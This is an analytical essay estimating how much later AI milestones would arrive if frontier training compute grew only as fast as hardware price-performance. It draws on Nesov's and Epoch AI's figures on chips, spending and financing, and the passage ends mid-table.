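# How AGI forecasts change if frontier training compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper

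## The question and the quantities it turns on

Companies train AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. The amount of computation in the largest training runs, or "training compute", has grown about fourfold a year. Most of that growth comes from developers spending more on chips each year. A smaller part comes from better chips, which provide about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year.

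Spending can't rise at that pace indefinitely. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates that a training system on the current trend would cost about $770 billion by 2030, which he doubts anyone will pay unless AI has become far more useful by then. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that the leading labs' compute has been growing faster than the world's total stock of AI chips. Once the labs hold most of that stock, their compute can grow only as fast as factories produce more chips. If spending stopped rising altogether, compute would grow only because hardware gets cheaper, a scenario called price-performance-only growth below. Many forecasts of advanced AI extrapolate from years of fourfold growth, so the question is how much later the same milestones would arrive if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year.

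### Compute and what stretches it

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed the cluster could have performed roughly 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The actual total was 4 × 10²⁵, about 40% of the maximum, because chips spend part of any training run waiting for data. OpenAI's GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. "Frontier" training compute means the compute used in the largest training runs of the time.

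Labs also use chips to test research ideas before a final training run. This experiment compute and training compute together make up R&D compute, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses to predict AI progress. The paper's total excludes the chips that serve customers.

Price-performance is the amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so a billion dollars bought about 38,000 of them. The same billion spent on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips bought 2.3 times as much computing power. Price-performance improves in jumps like this one, as buyers move to a new generation of chips, and the improvement averages 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about twice as much computing power after two years and 5.4 times as much after five.

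Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability. If that factor is three, and a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train last year, an equally capable model takes 3 × 10²⁵ this year and 10²⁵ next year. Despite its name, algorithmic progress includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. The true factor is very uncertain. One estimate, from an Epoch AI newsletter, is about ten, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. Three is a convenient and fairly cautious number for examples.

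Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A lab that uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as last year's gets a model as good as the old methods would have produced with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth factors also multiply, so if training compute quadruples in a year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale of training.

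The same arithmetic applies to training costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes how cheaper hardware and better algorithms both lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. With hardware price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, that cost falls 4.2-fold a year, and the effective compute a lab can buy on a fixed budget grows at the same rate. So AI progress would continue after spending levelled off, provided researchers kept finding better methods at the old rate. Whether they would is a large part of the dispute over how long the delay would be.

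### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI that can do almost any intellectual task that people can do. Because the term is loose, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly uses narrower milestones instead. One is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. An AI meets this standard if the company, with no human programmers and the AI running on 5% of its compute, would work as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI at all. A much more advanced milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that would outperform the best humans at virtually every cognitive task by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional.

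Transformative AI is instead defined by its consequences, as AI with an impact at least as big as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, and forecast transformative AI with a median date of 2050.

By contrast, researchers can measure time horizon today. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system's chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is defined the same way. OpenAI's o3 had a 50%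 horizon of about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes them several times faster. It doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and unlike most people's jobs, they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

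Predicting a milestone from a time horizon therefore requires judging how long a horizon the milestone needs. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project is unsure whether an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or of a hundred years.

Forecasts of different milestones therefore shouldn't be compared date for date. The same person could predict an Automated Coder in 2032 and transformative AI in 2050 without contradiction. Even definitions that sound alike can produce very different answers. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The two medians are 69 years apart, even though a machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job. The effect of a slowdown on a forecast is easier to assess,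 so long as the milestone stays the same before and after.

### Why growth rates go by their logarithms

Because growth compounds, fourfold and 1.4-fold annual growth are best compared by how long each takes to produce the same total increase. Comparing the annual percentage increases, 300% and 40%, overstates the difference by making the second rate seem seven and a half times slower. Dividing 4 by 1.4 understates it, at a little under three times.

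Compute that grows by a factor g each year takes ln F / ln g years to grow by a factor F, where ln is the natural logarithm. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years at fourfold growth and 13.7 years at 1.4-fold. A doubling takes 6 months and about 25 months respectively. Whatever the size of the increase, F cancels out of the ratio and leaves

ln 4 / ln 1.4 ≈ 4.1.

Growth at 1.4-fold a year is about 4.1 times slower than growth at fourfold.

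The result changes little with the choice of source. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Both rates are higher than the round numbers above, but their ratio is also about four. Nesov starts from 3.55-fold annual growth in training systems and gets a ratio of 3.7. He projects a 2,000-fold increase over the six years from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until 2050.

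### From a slower pace to a later date

The slowdown factor, k, is how many times longer a given gain in capability takes after the slowdown than before it. If capability depended on training compute alone, k would be 4.1. If algorithmic progress stays at threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year instead of twelvefold, and k is ln 12 / ln 4.2, or about 1.7. If algorithmic progress instead slows in the same proportion as compute, k is again 4.1. The model of Whitfill and colleagues has the same proportionality, so halving the logarithmic growth rate of R&D compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

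Now suppose that a milestone lies T years away if current trends hold, and that progress slows after s years. When the slowdown arrives, s years' worth of progress is complete and T − s years' worth remains. Each of those remaining years now takes k years, so the milestone comes after s + k(T − s) years. Subtracting the original T gives the delay:

delay = (T − s)(k − 1).

If the milestone comes before the slowdown, there is no delay.

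If a milestone would be four years away without a slowdown, and growth slows in two years, two years' worth of progress remains at that point. That progress takes 3.4 years at k = 1.7, a delay of 1.4 years, and 8.2 years at k = 4.1, a delay of 6.2 years. The table shows the results for other dates.

| Years to milestone on trend (T) | Years until slowdown (s) | Delay at k = 1.7 | Delay at k = 4.1 |
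|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 4 | 1 | 2.1 years | 9.3 years |
| 8 | 2 | 4.2 years | 18.6 years |

More distant milestones are delayed longer, because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period. If the slowdown starts in two years, moving a milestone from four years away to eight triples the delay. Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern in their projections. AI's ability to complete tasks that take a person a month is delayed by about four years at 50% reliability and by seven at 80%, which AI would reach later even without a slowdown. A slowdown also widens disagreements between forecasters. Two people who expect AGI in four and eight years disagree by four years, but if both accept a slowdown in two years with k = 4.1, they disagree by more than sixteen.

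The start date matters as much as the depth of the slowdown, since the formula multiplies one by the other. In the four-year example, starting the slowdown one year later halves the delay. Halving it without changing the start date would require k to fall from 4.1 to about 2.5.

The formula assumes that progress would otherwise be steady and that the change comes all at once, but spending might well taper off over several years. T also has to come from a forecast that doesn't already include a slowdown. The AI Futures Project already projects slower growth in compute, so adding the full delay to its dates would count part of the slowdown twice.

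The variable s refers to when AI progress slows, which may be well after compute growth does. One commenter on Nesov's essay argues that labs take time to learn how to use much larger clusters, and that research on a fixed stock of chips runs into diminishing returns only gradually. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, he would expect progress to be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. That is a guess, but a two-year lag would remove the entire delay in the four-year example.

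For any given milestone, the size of the delay depends on k and on when the slowdown starts. The value of k depends in particular on how far algorithmic progress can continue when compute grows more slowly.

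## What frontier compute growth is made of, and what remains when spending is flat

The fall in compute growth from fourfold to 1.4-fold is a rounded summary of several trends. Labs buy more chips each year, buy better ones, and run them for longer. If spending stopped rising, these trends would end at different times, and some would still add a little growth.

### Chips, run length and money

Epoch AI recommends summarising recent growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year. Its estimate for frontier language models is fivefold, with a 90% interval of four to six.

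Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each component of training compute, using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time. The shares of growth below are based on the logarithms of the median growth rates.

| Component | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
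| Performance per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three medians multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth in total compute, because Epoch AI has data on different components for different models.

Price-performance improves more slowly than performance per chip because newer chips cost more. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computing power, an increase of close to 1.5-fold a year over nine years.

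*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates both the cost of buying the hardware and the amortised cost of a training run, which is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but the training run used up only about $40 million, including energy. Purchase costs for frontier models grew 2.5-fold a year and amortised costs 2.4-fold. Part of the growth in amortised cost comes from longer runs. After removing that part, Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware budgets grew about twofold a year.

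These numbers are roughly consistent. If hardware budgets grow twofold a year, price-performance 1.4-fold and run length 1.5-fold, compute grows 4.2-fold a year. On a log scale, bigger hardware budgets account for about half of that growth, longer runs for 28% and cheaper computation for 23%. Longer runs also cost more, because they tie up chips that could be used for other work. If their share is counted as spending, about three-quarters of the growth came from spending.

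Spending seems to have grown faster lately. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's compute spending is rising threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon, even if spending keeps growing. A lab aiming for the best possible model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of L years provides effective compute proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is greatest when L = 1/r. If algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold, r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same figure and estimates that runs, which have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, would reach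 that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit on the length of a training run rises when progress slows, because labs gain less by waiting to start. If algorithmic progress fell to 1.3-fold a year, the same formula would give a best length of 21 months. A lab could then put about two and a half times as much compute into each model without buying more chips, though it would have to wait longer for the result. That one-off gain equals 2.7 years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

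### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov tracks the speed of the largest training systems, not how long they run. For his compute totals from 2024 onwards, he assumes runs of about 3.5 months at 40% of maximum speed. The A100, H100 and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia chips.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
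| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, projected | not specified | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

From 2022 to 2026 the speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Nesov divides this growth between spending and better hardware. He estimates that an H100 costs about $45,000 and a Blackwell chip about $55,000, including servers, networking and buildings. A Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a dollar buys about twice as much speed as it did two years earlier. That is 1.42-fold a year, in line with the long-run trend.

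Over the same two years, the cost of the whole system rises from around $4.5 billion to around $25 billion, or 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030.

If a company builds the 2028 system and spending then levels off, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves. His figure of 22 years for the next 2,000-fold increase follows from an improvement of 1.4 times a year, since ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 is about 22.6.

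### What companies built

Nesov's 2026 system was a forecast he made in 2025. He was describing the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where the cloud company Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the completed site at the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s, close to the 1.1 million that Nesov's numbers imply.

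Half of the site's capacity was running by May 2026 and three-quarters by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began operating around the start of November (its *Changelog* shows an earlier estimate of July). A 3.5-month training run on the whole site therefore couldn't have finished in 2026. The largest run in Epoch AI's published findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of what Nesov expected from a 2026 system. This is weak evidence against his forecast, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading labs' models after early 2025.

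Other sites give a similar growth rate. Epoch AI puts the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and the largest one now, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at an estimated 1.5 million. That is slightly more than threefold growth a year.

Abilene cost $31.2 billion, more than Nesov expected. That is about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, against his estimate of $45,000 in 2024, so price-performance improved only 1.2-fold a year. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may not include the same costs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects that OpenAI's next site nearby will have 3.6 million H100-equivalents for $53 billion, or about $14,600 each. Epoch AI expects completion at the end of 2028, two years after Abilene, which would mean an improvement of 1.45-fold a year between the two sites. From 2024 to 2028, the rate would be about 1.3-fold a year.

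Nesov's 2028 system would be as powerful as 15 million H100s, about four times as powerful as Shackelford. A lab could make up some of the difference by training across several sites. But in a reply to a reader, Nesov said a two-gigawatt site was more likely in 2028 than the five-gigawatt site his trend required. Epoch AI now projects that Shackelford will be a two-gigawatt site.

### Reasons to expect more than 1.4-fold

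Several of Nesov's readers thought that compute would keep growing faster than price-performance. One of them estimated its growth from chip production instead of budgets, treating training compute as the product of the computation per square millimetre of chip, the total area of chips the world produces, the share of those chips used in one training run, and the length of the run. For the next three years, the commenter projected yearly growth of 1.35-fold in computation per area, 1.65-fold in production and 1.5-fold in share. If run length stayed constant, training compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Nesov's 3.55.

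Some of the growth in production is temporary. The commenter estimated that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of these chips, so AI companies could still take over capacity from other customers. The commenter expected that after this, production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chips would improve 1.2-fold a year, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year.

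But if total spending is flat while the area of chips produced grows 1.3-fold a year, the price per square millimetre has to fall by 23% a year. Nesov doesn't expect it to fall at all, because advanced chips are becoming more complicated to make. So the 1.56-fold figure is hard to reconcile with flat spending. The two of them eventually agreed that about 1.55-fold a year was plausible until 2045, which Nesov gets by combining 1.4-fold price-performance growth with spending that grows 1.1-fold a year.

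Nesov bases his argument for that growth in spending on the dot-com bubble. The largest capital projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If AI follows the same pattern, the largest companies of 2050 will be able to spend $420 billion a year, three times $140 billion. Nesov assumes that one training system can absorb two years of this spending, so its cost reaches $840 billion, and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives in about 2045 instead of 2050. Without the two-year assumption, spending would grow threefold rather than sixfold, and the increase would arrive about three years early rather than five.

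He also doesn't expect smooth growth. He thinks a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 would bankrupt many AI companies, and that spending would then recover from a lower level. In that case, companies would buy less compute in the early 2030s than in the flat-spending scenario. If spending halved, it would take two years of hardware progress for yearly compute purchases to return to their previous level.

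Chips could also get cheaper if Nvidia made less profit on them. Nesov estimates the full cost of an H100 system at about $49,000 per chip, including $33,800 for the server. If 90% of the server's price were profit, and competition eliminated all of it, the total would fall by about 60%. At 1.4-fold a year, that would save 2.8 of the 22.5 years. This is an upper limit, because in a later reply he put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre, and eliminating that would save less than a year. Competition may also reduce the margin before spending levels off, in which case the price cut would add to growth during the fast period instead of the slow one.

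Google already avoids most of this margin by designing its own chips. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI cautions that the comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its suppliers, not what an outside customer would pay Google.

### Where the 1.4-fold trend comes from

The long-run estimates of price-performance, including the series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), are based on how fast chips calculate with 32-bit numbers. Cottier and colleagues use a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.38-fold, and note that it omits the gains from less precise number formats. Labs can train models with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. By Nesov's figures, going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the compute available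 for a run. That equals about two years of price-performance growth at 1.4-fold a year, but labs can halve the number of bits only a few times.

Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49-fold a year avoids this problem by multiplying the number of operations by the bits in each, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't count as progress. But the estimate covers only three years, and most of the growth came from one change of chip generation. Price-performance rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The 90% interval runs from 1.36 to 1.66, so the data don't establish that the trend has sped up.

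A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* split the growth in computation per unit area into two parts. Manufacturers have been fitting about 1.25 times as many transistors into the same area each year, and Nvidia's designs have been getting about 1.1 times as much computation out of each transistor. The commenter expects transistor density to grow more slowly from now on, at 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year, with occasional jumps from new ways of making chips. Computation per unit area would then grow about 1.25-fold a year until 2045.

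To get back to 1.4-fold yearly growth in price-performance, the commenter assumes that a dollar buys 1.1 times more chip area each year. Part of this comes from manufacturing getting 5% cheaper each year, and the rest from a one-time fourfold gain spread over the years as Nvidia's margin shrinks. Adding Nesov's 2.8 years to this version of the 1.4-fold trend would therefore count the falling margin twice. Without the falling margin, the commenter's numbers give growth of only about 1.3-fold a year.

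Cottier and colleagues attribute only 44% of the amortised hardware and energy costs of training to AI chips, with 29% going to the rest of the server and 17% to the network connecting the servers. Nesov thinks savings may come from advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one unit, so that the same amount of computation needs less surrounding equipment. Price-performance could then keep improving for a while even if transistors stopped shrinking. He doesn't claim to know what will drive the trend in the 2030s, but extrapolates it because it has continued for decades, even though it was always hard to predict what specifically would sustain it.

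### Whether flat spending would slow the hardware too

Another commenter objected that price-performance itself depends on spending. Chips get better because companies like Nvidia spend more and more on research, which they fund from chip sales. If sales level off, so does the research budget, and the commenter expected efficiency improvements to drop to near zero.

This seems too strong, since a constant research budget still pays for some progress. For example, price-performance might depend entirely on cumulative spending, with 2.35-fold yearly growth in spending producing the 1.4-fold trend. In that case, if spending became flat, price-performance would improve by about 20% in the first year and only 7% in the fifth.

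Even that is probably too pessimistic. Hardware was improving at a similar rate long before anyone spent billions on AI chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research group AI Impacts that computation per dollar on ordinary computer processors historically grew 1.35-fold a year, doubling every 2.3 years. But the semiconductor industry was growing throughout that period, so we can't tell from its record what happens when revenue stops growing.

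Nesov replied that new semiconductor technology takes many years to develop, and that the benefits of the 2022–2030 spending boom mostly haven't appeared yet. If spending drives hardware progress, the 2030s might be a good decade for hardware, with the slowdown coming later. If it doesn't, a plateau in spending matters less. He accepted that the slowdown would be more severe if price-performance stopped improving.

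The result is quite sensitive to this rate, as the table shows.

| Yearly growth in compute | Times slower than fourfold growth | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 7.6 | 42 |
| 1.3-fold | 5.3 | 29 |
| 1.4-fold | 4.1 | 23 |
| 1.55-fold | 3.2 | 17 |

A fall in price-performance growth from 1.4-fold to 1.3-fold would add about as many years as Nesov's modest growth in spending would remove. The case for growth below 1.4-fold seems at least as good as the case for growth above it, particularly after the first decade.

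### The stock of installed chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that flat capital spending can keep increasing the stock of compute for years because chips last for several years. A company that buys the same dollar amount each year adds to its stock until old chips retire as fast as new ones arrive.

The article doesn't quantify the effect, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Suppose that annual purchases of compute grew fourfold a year until spending levelled off and 1.4-fold a year after that, and that every chip works for five years. In the table, purchases in the last year of rising spending equal 1.

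| Years after spending levels off | Compute bought that year | Compute installed | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.0-fold |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.0-fold |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.6-fold |
| 4 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 5.4 | 15.3 | 1.4-fold |

During rapid growth, older purchases add little to the installed stock, which is only 1.33 times the latest year's purchases. Four years after spending plateaus, it is 2.85 times. This 2.1-fold rise relative to yearly purchases is equivalent to about 2.3 years of growth at 1.4-fold. Most of the slowdown still comes in the first year, when growth falls from fourfold to twofold, but growth doesn't reach 1.4-fold until the fifth year.

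The gain shrinks to about 1.7-fold either if chips last three years instead of five or if purchases had been growing only 2.5-fold a year before the plateau, which is Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide growth since 2024. Running the old chips alongside the new ones would also take more electricity. Abilene and Shackelford both cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. If the ratio of cost to power stays constant, the five-year stock would need about 3.3 times as much power after the plateau as before it.

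Buildings and power supplies can outlast the chips, which lets compute grow a little more. Nesov imagines a company spending $200 billion every two years, $140 billion on computing hardware and $60 billion on other infrastructure. Once the company could reuse its old sites, it could spend the $60 billion on hardware too and buy 43% more, a gain of about one year.

Whether AI labs benefit from the growing stock depends on whose spending is flat. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and their rent covers old chips as well as new ones. If a lab's yearly rental bill stopped rising, its compute would grow only as fast as rental prices fell, and it would gain nothing extra from the accumulation of chips. Rental prices don't always follow hardware costs. Epoch AI reports that they rose by about 30% in 2026 because of high demand. The calculation above applies when the companies that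 buy the chips hold their spending flat and the labs can afford to rent a growing stock.

Older chips also help less with the largest training runs than with other work. They are slower and sit in separate data centres, so using them for a single large run means spreading it across several sites. Experiments are usually smaller and can run wherever there are spare chips. The compute available for research might therefore keep growing for a few years after growth in the largest training runs slows.

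## When spending growth could level off, and how sharply

Spending was still rising steeply in late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In January the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October their plans had risen to $720–740 billion. Microsoft had just cut its planned spending by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

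Most companies expect to spend more in 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecasts a significant increase, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise spending from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. But Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

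LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If the bank counts the same four companies, that is about 1.6 times their 2026 total. If they spent that much and price-performance improved 1.4-fold, they would buy 2.2 times as much compute as in 2026, still well below fourfold growth.

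### Whether investors will keep paying

Spending can keep multiplying only if investors expect each larger round to earn back its cost. The $770 billion training system that Nesov's trend implies for 2030 would have to earn over $150 billion a year for five years to recover its purchase price. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. This is the company's own forecast, and it comes from unnamed sources. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Annualised revenue scales up a short recent period to a full year, so it is well above what Anthropic had received over the previous twelve months.

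OpenAI's spending plans have grown along with its sales. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, and in a July presentation it raised this to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) compares the new total with a projected tenfold rise in revenue. The time-horizon forecast of Whitfill and colleagues uses an older projection, from 2025.

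These totals imply slower growth than OpenAI has had so far. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If the projections cover 2026 to 2030 and spending rises at a steady rate, February's $600 billion implies growth of 1.45-fold a year and July's $856 billion implies 1.65-fold. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, OpenAI's compute would grow 2.0-fold a year on the February plan and 2.3-fold on the July plan. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025.

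The growth would probably come early. OpenAI forecasts that its data centres will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year until then, and its compute somewhat faster because newer chips use less energy per computation. Growth after 2027 would then have to be slower than the average.

Money is getting harder to raise. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua. AI companies have borrowed to make up the difference. Head Topics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at over $500 billion. But *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that new borrowing fell from $113 billion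 in June to $23 billion in September.

Lenders now want higher returns. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) reports that the best-rated data-centre bonds yield about 7%, up from less than 5% at the start of the year. Bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, yield about 17.5%. Chips wear out quickly, so most of each loan payment goes towards the purchase price, which limits how much higher rates alone add to the cost of compute. Repaying a five-year loan costs 6% more each year at 7% interest than at 5%, and 37% more at 17.5%.

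Some lenders have stopped lending at any interest rate, which is a more serious problem. The head of Ares Management, a large investment firm, said it would stay out of chip loans because he couldn't judge how fast the chips lose value. According to Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom*, the head of Nebius, another company that rents out chips, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". Mint adds that opposition to new data centres was a major issue in the US midterm elections.

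The four largest companies can still borrow cheaply. Over three months, the extra interest that investors demand on bonds from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose by only 0.15 percentage points, compared with 1.18 points for data-centre projects, according to Head Topics. For now, this suggests that weaker builders will drop out while the strongest continue, which would slow growth without stopping it. Forecasters have predicted a slowdown too early before. In August 2025, the research firm Omdia expected the market for AI data-centre chips to grow from $207 billion that year to only $286 billion by 2030, or about 7% a year.

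### Why larger projects take longer

Investors may want to see what one round of spending earned before they pay for the next. In a 2025 essay, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argue that this wait gets longer as projects grow. They define lead time as the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, and estimate it from whatever takes longest to obtain at each scale.

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
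|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

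A five-year delay requires delays to build up over repeated rounds of investment, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, and adding a year for each would give a delay of less than two years. Suppose each round multiplies a lab's compute by the same factor and lasts as long as the lead time, which grows by a year for each tenfold increase in spending. The trillion-dollar cluster then arrives 4.9 years late if a round takes one year at $15 billion, but only 2.4 years late if it takes two years at that level, as the table suggests.

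Under either assumption, growth in spending slows gradually, from 2.2-fold a year to between 1.45- and 1.6-fold by mid-2030. Because hardware also gets cheaper, compute would then grow between 2.0- and 2.3-fold a year, about the same as OpenAI's own plans imply.

Edelman and Ho acknowledge that builders can sometimes go much faster. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors could also stop waiting for results if benchmarks became good enough to predict what a model would earn. Edelman and Ho doubt that any of this would prevent a slowdown, but they think the effect could be half as large as their estimate.

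The first year of evidence is mixed. OpenAI's compute spending sped up in 2026, and companies have committed huge sums before seeing the returns. UDN reports that Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September 2026. But construction delays have started to affect payments. Infobae reports that Oracle invoked a contract clause for events beyond its control so it could postpone payments if a large data centre in New Mexico is late. The mechanism seems real, but a year per tenfold increase is still a guess.

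### What suppliers could deliver

If investors keep paying, physical limits probably allow rapid growth until about 2030. In a feasibility study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by then.

| Constraint | Available for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
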